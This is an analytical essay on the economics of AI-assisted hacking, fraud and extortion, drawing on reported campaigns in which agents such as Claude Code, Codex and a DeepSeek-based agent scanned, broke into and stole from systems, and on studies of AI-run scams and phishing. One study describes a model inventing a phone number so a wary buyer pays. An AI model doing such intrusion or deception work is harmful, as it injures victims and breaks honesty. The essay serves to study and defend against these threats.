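Lohn cautions that unreliable attackers' failures can give them away. In the formula, this risk is part of F, which may grow with the number of attempts. More attempts give defenders more chances to notice the campaign, trace it to its source and disrupt it, including the attacks that are still going well. Defenders also share what they find, so if one company detects a new technique, others can soon block it. A failure in one place can therefore lower the success rate elsewhere.

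GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organizations. All 30 attempts depended on Anthropic, which could end them at the same time, so their chances of success were not independent.

Agents can also expose their operators by accident. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent built on a DeepSeek model in May 2026. Following his instruction, the agent shared files from his main working folder instead of a separate one, which made his keys, target lists, attack tools and session logs public. Unit 42 could then reconstruct the campaign and trace him to Zhuhai, China. He had been careful in other ways, emptying folders after use and turning off some logging.

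Such accidents resemble the rare, expensive errors that employers fear. In the example with a $4 attempt and a $500 prize, suppose one failure in 1,000 exposes the attacker and costs him $20,000. This adds $20 to F and raises the break-even rate from 0.8% to 4.6%. A campaign with an 8% success rate would still pay. If exposure cost $100,000, the break-even rate would be about 17%, and the same campaign would lose money. At an 8% success rate, the attacks stop paying once the average failure costs more than about $39.

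Whether exposure costs anything like $20,000 depends on who can act on it. The control panels of the criminals' visible copies of Cairn contained passwords and access keys, and iXBT reports that a scanning program confirmed 11% of the secrets it found there as valid. But as Lohn points out, criminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims. A hacker whom the police cannot reach may lose only some accounts and servers, in which case F stays small even if anyone can read his files.

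A government that wants to sabotage a rival's power grid without starting a war has more to lose from a failed attack than a thief with a list of online shops. A failed or misdirected attack by a state can bring diplomatic trouble or retaliation, so Lohn thinks officials may be unwilling to delegate such operations to agents that make many errors. They may even demand more reliability than human experts have, because today they reserve many of these decisions for experts.

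Time also limits retries. An attacker who has to disable a system before a crisis ends, or steal a file before its owner deletes it, can make only so many attempts. Lohn notes that defenders may then need only a few successes, if these delay the attacker long enough.

### When attempts fail for the same reason

Unit 42's case also shows that a long list of targets may contain few or none that can be exploited. The hacker's agent first searched for installations of a program for building AI applications and found 84. It identified one running a vulnerable version, but that installation lacked a setting the attack required. The agent concluded that probably none of the 84 was exploitable. It then compared ten other product families and switched to a program for automating office workflows, which had more than 25,000 installations in China alone.

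The agent sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. This attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, but the forms the agent found required a login. It scanned more than 50 further installations and found no open form. The recovered logs contain no successful break-in.

The same hacker did better than the agent. Unit 42 confirmed that he took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers, all in attacks he carried out by hand. His results aren't directly comparable with the agent's, because he attacked different products through different flaws. Together, he and the agent tried to exploit more than 460 targets, so about 3% of the known attempts succeeded. The true rate is uncertain because he had deleted a list with an unknown number of further targets.

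If the agent had made 120 independent attempts with a 3% success rate, the chance of at least one success would have been about 97%. But the attempts were not independent, because the agent was testing only two ideas. The first attack failed because of a missing setting and the second because of a login requirement, no matter how many installations the agent looked at.

A simple model shows how much it matters whether attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all the sites on a list share a protection that defeats a method of attack, and a 40% chance that the method works on one site in five. The average success rate is 8%, as in the Cairn campaign. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 57% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 100. In the model, it is 36% after ten and never rises above 40%.

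The average number of successes is the same in both cases, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are independent. So the break-even formula still holds for an attacker who uses many different methods over the years, but someone who relies on one method now has a 60% chance of never succeeding. The formula also gives misleading results when a success rate from one group of targets is applied to another. An 8% success rate against online shops is little evidence of how often the same agents would succeed against banks.

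Shared causes also let the attacker learn from his failures. If his first 20 attempts in the model all fail, the method is almost certainly useless, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 8% to about 0.15%, well below the 0.8% he needs. He should then change his method, having lost only $80, unless a very long list of similar sites remains. The agent in Unit 42's case did much the same when it gave up on the first program. A patient attacker who never adapts gains least from repeated attempts, because he keeps spending money on a method he already has reason to think is useless.

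Switching to another AI model may not help. The security companies Irregular and Wiz tested three leading models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten laboratory challenges that imitated real website vulnerabilities. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes the agents as highly proficient when they had a specific task. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that every model solved the same nine challenges. If each model had failed one challenge at random, the chance of all three failing the same one would have been 1 in 100. One unsolved challenge is weak evidence, and newer models may well solve it, but the result suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses.

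The test also shows how cheap successes can be when the method suits the target. Irregular reports the expected cost per success, including failed runs, which is c/p. For one challenge with a listed bounty of $3,000, this was less than $1. Even if the success rate had been 3,000 times lower, the expected cost would have been less than the bounty. When the agents had to search a broad area instead of a specific target, they did worse and the cost rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, which hardly matters at these prices. Real companies also have defenders who may notice the search.

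How much an attacker gains from trying more ideas depends on how much they overlap with the defender's. Lohn imagines a strong defensive agent that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weaker attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a larger pool, the attacker needs only one weakness the defender has missed. If the defender has fixed 99.9% of the weaknesses the attacker might find, each one the attacker tries has a 0.1% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of a thousand works is 63%. If the defender instead finds and fixes everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no chance.

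Real attackers and defenders are presumably somewhere between the two. The shared result in Irregular's test fits the second picture better, while one of the break-ins in the Cairn campaign fits the first. Reuters reports that the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for the company's other systems, found a control panel and broke in through it after hours of trial and error. Because they changed their approach, whatever stopped one attempt would not necessarily stop the next.

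If attackers make ten times as many independent attempts, defenders have to cut the success rate to a tenth to keep the number of break-ins constant. But if the attempts all depend on the same weakness, one good default setting can stop thousands of them. Unit 42 says the agent failed by a narrow margin, since installations with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

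## How choosing weak targets lowers the skill an attack needs

A thief can skip difficult targets and look for easier ones, so his tool only has to work on the weakest, whereas a clerk has to process all the invoices that arrive, including one in a foreign currency with a page missing.

Suppose 10,000 systems are open to the internet and 2% of them have a password that anyone could guess. A tool that can only guess common passwords fails on the other 9,800, however often it runs, but it opens 200. To open 400, an attacker can run the same tool on twice as many systems. The attacker can ignore the systems that the tool fails to open, whereas an employer who gives an agent only the easy tasks still has to pay somebody to do the hard ones.

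Sorting the targets beforehand makes an attack cheaper. Suppose a thief's tool can break into 200 of 10,000 systems, and each attempt costs $4. Attacking all of them costs $40,000, or $200 per break-in. Now suppose a quick scan of negligible cost flags 90% of the weak systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The thief attacks the 670 flagged systems and gets into 180, at about $15 per break-in. His success rate rises from 2% to 27% with the same tool.

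### Six hundred firewalls

A campaign in early 2026 came close to the invented example. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. These devices control the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. The attacker looked for firewalls whose administration page was open to the internet and tried common passwords, which was enough where the owner required no second proof of identity. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had used flaws in the firewalls themselves. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* notes that the victims had nothing else obvious in common.

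AWS rates the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. He used AI services from at least two companies to write his tools and plan his attacks. The tools did what he needed but failed in unusual conditions. This mattered little because he could skip the networks where they failed.

The attacker's limits became clearer once he was past the firewall. The firewalls' stored settings contained passwords and a map of the network behind them, and in several organizations he then copied every user's login details. But according to his own notes, he also failed repeatedly because victims had installed security patches or closed the connections he needed. When a standard attack failed, he couldn't work out why or devise another. He generally gave up on systems with basic protections, such as patches, strong logins and monitoring, and moved on to less protected ones.

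An attacker can select targets only by weaknesses visible from outside. A bad firewall password is a poor guide to how well the owner protects the servers behind it, so the later steps may still be hard. 600 firewalls do not mean 600 organizations in serious trouble, because some belonged to the same organization and others may have had well-protected servers behind them.

The attacker targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before they encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom. AWS calls this potential preparation for ransomware and does not report that he deployed any or received a payment. It also does not say how many firewalls he tried and failed to enter. How much AI contributed is a matter of judgement, since criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before they had language models. AWS bases its view on the amount and variety of custom software, which it thinks would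 once have required a larger and more skilled team.

### A near-novice with a stolen agent

Another attacker appears to have known even less. He had copied AI agents onto someone else's server. When the owner noticed the intrusion, they downloaded his working folder and gave it to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and break-ins at at least 14 companies. These counts are weak evidence of his success rate, because a single attack can take many sessions.

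In many cases the attacker gave only vague instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The models were at least a generation old when the researchers wrote their report. The safeguards rarely hindered him, and the logs contain ten policy violations in total.

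He was also careless. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. A spy who had to stay hidden for years could not risk such mistakes, but they did not stop this man from copying companies' data.

There is no evidence that the attacker made any money. Claude drafted a report on each successful break-in, estimating what the stolen data might be worth, and ranked the companies in a file titled "Goldmine". An agent's estimate of a ransom doesn't show that anyone would pay it. Help Net Security reports that the logs contain no confirmation of a sale or a theft of funds. The attacker could have sold data without telling the agents, so this doesn't prove that he earned nothing.

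He apparently did not pay for Claude either. The installation had belonged to a software developer whose server an intruder broke into on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, the entire installation was on a machine the attacker controlled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In such cases, attackers use AI access that one weak target paid for to attack others.

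### Nine government agencies

Weakly protected systems can hold valuable data. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The evidence comes from the Israeli firm Gambit Security, which published its full report on 10 April, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports the theft of 195 million citizen records and 150 gigabytes of data. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the theft must have affected far fewer than 195 million people.

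The operator was more involved than the one in the OALABS case. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, an average of about five commands per prompt and 120 prompts per agency. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on the agencies' machines. Expert Insights says the attacker combined AI with manual techniques, so he was probably not a novice.

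ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies*, a short summary of Gambit's findings, lists outdated security practices as a significant factor. If that is right, the agencies were weak targets despite their importance, and we can't assume that owners protect systems in proportion to the value of what they hold. But one line in a summary is weak evidence. The attacker also seems to have wanted data from one particular government, which left him less free to switch targets than the attacker in the firewall case.

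Gambit had a commercial reason to publicize the case. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit released its first findings in February, when it also announced that it had raised $61 million from investors. Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic's response supports Gambit's claim that someone misused Claude, but not necessarily its damage figures.

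Researchers learned of all three campaigns because the attackers left their files where others could read them. So did the attackers whose logs the security group Cisco Talos studied for Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Careful attackers leave fewer files behind and are probably more skilled on average. The known cases therefore show that beginners can commit AI-assisted crime, but may exaggerate their share of it.

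### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) depends less on attackers' blunders. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein chose accounts for which they had enough detail. They summarized what each person had done with Claude and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

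Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years earlier, 16 techniques might have pointed to an experienced, well-funded group. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation. The espionage group GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several accounts in the lowest risk category had used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had connected the steps so that an agent could carry out most of them by itself.

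The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, but more people wanted help with work inside networks they had already entered, such as finding valid user accounts, though they were still a minority. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

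Anthropic scored its own data with a method it had devised. The method gives extra weight to certain techniques, so people who used them were likely to receive high scores. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Accounts with enough detail to analyse may also belong to unusually busy users, who have more opportunities to try different techniques.

The study counts what people used Claude for, whether or not it worked, and according to the study, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The FortiGate attacker had AI-written plans for a wide range of techniques but failed at most of the difficult ones. Skill may therefore still determine which systems a person can break into, even if it has little influence on what he can attempt. We would expect this if AI mostly helped unskilled people against weak targets.

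### Why most weak targets come to no harm

Most internet users, including most weak targets, seem to get through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because a criminal who attacks large numbers of people has to make money on average across everyone he attacks. An attack can therefore be unprofitable overall even if many of its targets would be profitable. For example, knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

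Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates how hard rare targets are to find. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. The quick scan in the invented example relied on a sign that was 18 times as common, which was enough when 2% of the systems were weak. If only one in 10,000 were weak, the same scan would give a success rate of about 0.18%, and each break-in would cost about $2,200 instead of $15.

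Even a successful break-in may yield no money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a password thief needs accomplices who receive the money and send it on irreversibly. Herley argues that the supply of these accomplices limits the business, because passwords are easy to steal.

An attack can reach millions of people cheaply only if each additional person costs the attacker almost nothing. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) contrasts such attacks with those that require some effort for every victim. In *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of slides on Herley's paper, Roitzsch illustrates the difference with a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If an attacker spent an hour on each person and valued that time at the minimum wage, $2,800 would cover only 386 people.

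### What cheaper attempts change

An agent can research each target individually without taking up a person's time. Suppose a person needs ten minutes, at a cost of $2, to find the name of a user's dog, and for one user in 1,000 that name opens an account from which the thief can keep $500. For a million users, the searches cost $2 million and bring in $500,000. If an agent can do each search for 10 cents, the cost falls to $100,000 and the scheme makes a profit of $400,000.

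Florêncio and Herley's reasoning still holds, but which attacks it rules out depends on how much an attempt costs. Herley himself considers cost the main restraint on attackers. He argues against the view that users must not neglect any defence, but accepts that it would be right if attacks cost nothing. Each fall in the cost of an attempt brings that view somewhat closer to the truth.

Agents are cheap compared with a skilled person's time but very expensive compared with spam. At the Cairn campaign's roughly $4 per attempt, one attempt costs as much as half a million spam emails. A thief therefore still has reason to search for promising targets with a simple program and send agents only to those. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. According to Anthropic, he got into most of the organizations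 he is known to have breached through this search and a similar one for software developers' credentials.

Cheaper attacks also make small groups of targets profitable. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarizes a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. If each victim yields $10, an attack that costs $50,000 to prepare is profitable only if it reaches more than 5,000 victims, while one that costs $500 needs more than 50. At the lower cost, obscure programs with few users would be worth attacking for the first time. Anthropic claims that obscurity no longer protects anyone, which seems too strong as long as every search costs something.

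Making money from a break-in is a separate problem. If it costs m per success, an attempt pays only if

p(G − m) > c

and no reduction in c helps while m is larger than G. The FortiGate and OALABS cases fit this, since the attackers got into hundreds of devices and 14 companies without any confirmed income.

G may fall as well. If break-ins become cheap, more criminals will compete for the same 200 weak systems, and the price of stolen access should drop. Roitzsch makes this point about hijacked computers, which lose value when criminals can produce them in large numbers. Victims also learn, and if the owners of those 200 systems chose better passwords, the thief's tool would open nothing, because it never worked on the other 9,800. Any one owner can easily stop an attacker who depends on weak targets, but it is hard to get so many owners to act.

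The argument from profit also gives little reassurance about attackers who don't want money. Someone who wants to embarrass a government or wreck a company's records doesn't have to turn access into cash, so m is close to zero. Herley, who limits his argument to crime for profit, notes that other attackers have often achieved their aim as soon as they get in. Their main obstacle was the effort of finding a weak system and breaking into it, which agents reduce.

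## Fraud and extortion, where the victim only has to believe

A fraudster needs only a story that one person will believe for long enough to send money or type in a password, so he doesn't have to find a weak system. The victim usually judges the story alone, within minutes, and often under a deadline the fraudster invented. An auditor may find a mistake in an ordinary invoice a year later, but a fraudulent email has succeeded once the transfer goes through, even if the victim notices five mistakes in it the next morning.

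Failed attempts also cost little. Most people who see through a fraudulent email delete it, and the sender loses a fraction of a cent. Some report it, which may get the sender blocked and spoil his attempts on other people. He often loses the most on people who believe the story at first and change their minds later.

### Why an absurd story can pay

Many emails that offer a share of stolen riches say they come from Nigeria, although almost everyone has heard of Nigerian scams. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) notes that the senders lie about other things and could easily name another country. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) explains that naming Nigeria saves them work. Sending the emails takes little effort, but somebody has to deal with the people who reply, and a person who becomes suspicious after two weeks of correspondence has wasted the scammer's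 time. Herley calls such people false positives. An email that most readers find comical keeps these false positives from replying, so the scammer hears mainly from the most gullible.

Suppose N people receive the email and a share d of them would eventually pay. A share t of these potential victims reply, and so does a share f of everyone else. If each conversation costs the scammer C and each victim pays G, his profit is

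N × [dtG − (dt + (1 − d)f)C]

Take a million recipients, of whom 100 would eventually pay $2,000 each. A plausible email draws replies from 80 of the 100 and from 1% of the others, or about 10,000 people. An absurd email draws replies from only 50 of the 100, but also from only 100 of the others. The scammer's profit then depends on what a conversation costs him:

| Cost per conversation | Plausible email | Absurd email |
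|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$42,000 | $97,000 |
| $6 | $100,000 | $99,000 |
| $1 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 cents | $160,000 | $100,000 |

If each conversation costs $20, the scammer earns more with the absurd email, because he loses 30 victims but avoids nearly 10,000 pointless conversations. If each costs less than about $6, he earns more with the plausible email.

Scammers have as much trouble with rare victims as hackers do with rare weak systems. Herley shows that if potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall by a factor of 1,000. Scammers would do better if they learned to recognize potential victims, but they must first find many to learn from.

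### When the scammer's time is nearly free

If an AI model holds the conversations, the scammer has much less reason to drive sceptics away. He can send a plausible email and let the model talk to all 10,000 people who reply. Scams should therefore become more plausible, even if models write no better than scammers do. Cautious people should also encounter more of them, because a scammer can have the model spend days on someone who will probably never pay.

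In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether ordinary AI models would do this work. Ten models played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, with one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, typically within three turns. Squire spent no more than $18 on the models for buyers and sellers together, or about 2.5 cents for each buyer who paid.

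The guarded buyer would not pay without some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found, such as a full name or a phone number. This buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model agreed to play the seller. Some models made up the evidence. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, who paid in all 16. If these conversations cost about as much as the others, each payment from a guarded buyer cost roughly 9 cents to obtain, which makes even suspicious people worth targeting.

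However, the buyers were AI models instructed to want the furniture and to pay once their conditions were met, so the 61% does not estimate how many people would pay. The study is better evidence of the models' willingness to run the scam, which varied a great deal. Grok refused all 120 times, and Claude Opus usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which ruins the scam. But a scammer can choose his model, so if eight models out of ten refused, he could still use one of the other two.

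### Automated phishing

Phishing emails try to get the recipient to click a link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do the tailoring. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The share of recipients who clicked was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had improved.

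With about 25 people in each group, 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, so the study is too small to show that AI and experts are equally good. The comparison also favoured the AI in one respect, because the AI researched each recipient and wrote a separate email, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same participants and results, so it adds no independent evidence.

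A much larger experiment found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their system took an email address, searched the web for its owner and wrote a personalized email, using fairly small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware. Of the 3,310 people who received such an email, 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received generic emails. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients, 24% clicked.

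The human was clearly more persuasive, but the AI was far cheaper. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. If the researcher's time were worth $20 an hour, each of his emails would have cost $2.33 and each click almost $10. A criminal who only cares about the number of clicks would choose the AI, even though nine in ten of its emails fail, but one who needs a particular person to click would probably write the email himself.

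Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalized emails nearly triple the click rate, but this probably overstates the benefit. Only people with information online received them, and such people also clicked more often on generic emails, at a rate of roughly 6%. Among these people, personalization somewhat less than doubled the rate. The rates may also have been lower than a criminal would achieve, because the university had warned its staff a week before the first emails and a criminal could use stronger models. On the other hand, the researchers had arranged for the university's spam filter to let the emails through, although in a separate check the university's filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

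More information about the recipient did not always help. People with the longest profiles were about half as likely to click as the rest, perhaps because the AI used long profiles more vaguely, or because these people are more careful. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to rate AI-written phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. With each of the three increases in detail, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, so the most detailed emails had about twice the odds of the least detailed. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did a request through an unusual channel. Naming the wrong project can expose an email as phishing, even if a spelling mistake might not.

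The participants in this survey knew that the emails were fake, and what they said they would do may not match what they would actually do. Among people who did not intend to click, more detail made them less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. If that also happens in real offices, the recipient's colleagues are less likely to hear about a tailored email that fails.

Even after the victim clicks, the thief may need a password, a second proof of identity and a way to use the account.

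### A week with an artificial friend

Some frauds need the victim to go on believing for weeks. In romance-baiting scams, a stranger becomes a friend or lover by text message and then recommends a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI agent could build this kind of trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human. One was a person trained for six hours in the scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

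The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. They liked how attentive it was. The agent made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but apologizing for being forgetful was enough to keep their trust. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. They had apparently noticed the signs at the time but explained them away.

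These results come from only 22 people, so 46% and 18% are ten and four participants. The two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and the other for productivity, which could explain some of the difference. Participants had agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real victim can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than sending savings. On the other hand, the human partners lacked a professional scammer's months of practice.

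Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these scams, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. Those tasks look easy to automate. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies, but none described an agent running the whole scam. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

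Once a victim trusts the scammer, the syndicates have a senior specialist ask for the money, because a mistake at that point can waste weeks of work. Suppose the victim would lose $50,000, and the specialist succeeds 40% of the time while an AI succeeds 30% of the time. Using the AI would cost the syndicate an average of $5,000 per victim, probably much more than the specialist's time is worth. A scammer can therefore tolerate an agent that loses many strangers at the start, but not one that loses a few victims at the end. Relying on a specialist also limits how much free conversation weakens Herley's argument, because the specialist still needs to know which victims are worth his time.

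### Executives on a screen

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. The employee was at first suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer, but believed it after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an index of published reports, counts the use of AI in this case as confirmed and describes it as helping human attackers.

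The fake video had to be good enough to reassure an employee who was already suspicious, but it had to do little more. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had apparently prepared it in advance from public recordings, and that the figures on the screen gave orders with hardly any real interaction. An unexpected question from the employee might have exposed the fraud. As long as the victim did not interrupt, a short performance was enough, and the fraudsters did not need software that could imitate several executives in a live discussion.

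Staff at other companies recognized such fakes. In April 2024, an employee of the password company LastPass received calls and a voice message that imitated its chief executive. The employee ignored them because they were suspiciously urgent and came through WhatsApp, which the company did not normally use for business. That July, a Ferrari executive asked a caller who sounded like the chief executive to name the book the chief executive had just recommended, and the caller hung up. In October, employees of the security company Wiz noticed that a message in their chief executive's voice sounded like his public speeches rather than his normal way of talking. A fake meeting with the head of the advertising group WPP also failed. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists all four cases, but grades the use of AI in the Ferrari case as only suspected.

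Better audio would have helped the impersonator at Wiz, but not at LastPass, where the problem was the unusual channel, or at Ferrari, where the caller lacked a fact he needed. If a firm requires a second person to confirm large payments by calling a known number, the quality of the fake hardly matters.

We can't calculate a success rate from one famous success and four failures, because most attempts never become public. But if preparing such a fraud costs $10,000 and a success brings in $25 million, a gang breaks even with one success in 2,500 attempts. Few frauds can bring in that much, though, and the gang might run out of suitable companies before it succeeded.

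### A threat read out in bed

Extortion also depends on the victim believing that the extortionist can do harm and that paying will prevent it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* describes a case from a Unit 42 report of February 2026, in which a visibly drunk man recorded a threat from his bed, reading it word for word from a screen. An AI model had written the text and planned the extortion, including deadlines and pressure tactics. Unit 42 calls this "vibe extortion" and thinks the AI made the man look professional without making him any smarter.

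The case shows that someone with little skill, and in no state to use it, can produce a coherent threat. Infosecurity Magazine does not say whether the victim paid, so the case is not evidence that such threats succeed. The extortionist would have been more convincing if he had sent the text without the video. *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Unit 42's later commentary on the report, says that AI has made attacks faster and easier to scale but that team members have seen no meaningful shift in what attackers can do.

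A threat alone can work if the victim cannot check it in time. An extortionist might claim to have stolen a company's customer records and demand payment by the next day, when the company may need several days to find out whether the claim is true. His position is weaker if the company asks for a sample of the data and he has none.

### When the victim expects something back

Ransomware gangs sell victims the key that restores their encrypted files. Martin Zugec, a director at the security company Bitdefender, argues in The Hacker News that the gangs cannot tolerate unreliable AI because victims have to trust that paying works. If AI-written ransomware corrupts the key or sends stolen data to the wrong place even 5% of the time, he writes, the whole operation fails. Word spreads that paying is useless, and other gangs lose money as well.

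Zugec's 5% failure rate is an illustration, not a measurement, and its effect depends on what fails. If one victim in 20 gets nothing back, a risk-neutral victim who would pay $1 million for certain recovery should still be willing to pay up to $950,000, so the failures alone would not ruin a gang. If recovery instead fails independently on each computer, a company with 200 computers should expect to lose ten of them for good, and its chance of recovering all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. It might still pay for the other 190. The main danger to the gang is that victims hear of the failures and stop believing its promises.

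Something close to this happened with ransomware called Sicarii. Computer Weekly reports that the program creates a new key on each victim's machine, encrypts the files and then discards the part of the key needed to restore them, so not even the criminals can recover the files. The security company Halcyon told victims not to pay. It has moderate confidence that the developers used AI tools, which may have contributed to the mistake. This is worse than a 5% fault rate because the error affects every victim, though a single test would have revealed it.

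Testing is also the main problem for Zugec's argument. An AI model may write faulty code one time in five, but a criminal can test the code and use only a version that works. Ordinary software then does the encrypting, and it works the same way each time. Zugec concedes that people can use AI to produce mostly reliable malicious code quickly. His objection applies best to criminals who don't test their programs and to malware that gets new instructions from a model during the attack.

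Criminals can also avoid the need for a key by stealing data and threatening to publish it. A victim who pays to keep data secret receives only a promise that the criminals will delete it, and has no good way to check, so a gang can break that promise for a long time before anyone notices. But Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* reports that attackers still encrypted files in 78% of the extortion cases it handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more between 2021 and 2024. Zugec's objection therefore applies to a large part of the business.

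The objection matters most to a gang that wants to keep operating under the same name, demands large sums and deals with experienced negotiators. Those negotiators can ask it to decrypt a sample file and find out how it treated earlier victims. The objection matters much less to someone who plans to disappear after a few payments. Zugec himself mentions 0APT, a group that cheats both its victims and other criminals. He also expects AI to make $500 ransoms worthwhile if an attack costs $5. At those prices, one payment in 100 attacks covers the cost, and few small businesses would hire a negotiator over $500.

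Badly made ransomware can thus do a great deal of damage even if it earns criminals little. Sicarii's victims lose their files whether or not they pay.

### A job under a false name

North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send much of their pay to the government. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they increasingly use deepfakes to get through remote hiring. As is typical of fraud, the deception only has to convince a few people for a few hours, and a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 held several video interviews with such a worker and hired him, though he had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI.

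A fraudster who gets the job must also do the work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operators who could not write basic code or professional English on their own were using Claude both to pass interviews and to keep their jobs. Managers see the operators' output every week and can compare it with that of other employees. The employer has to keep believing that the worker is genuine, and acceptable work is the most convincing evidence.

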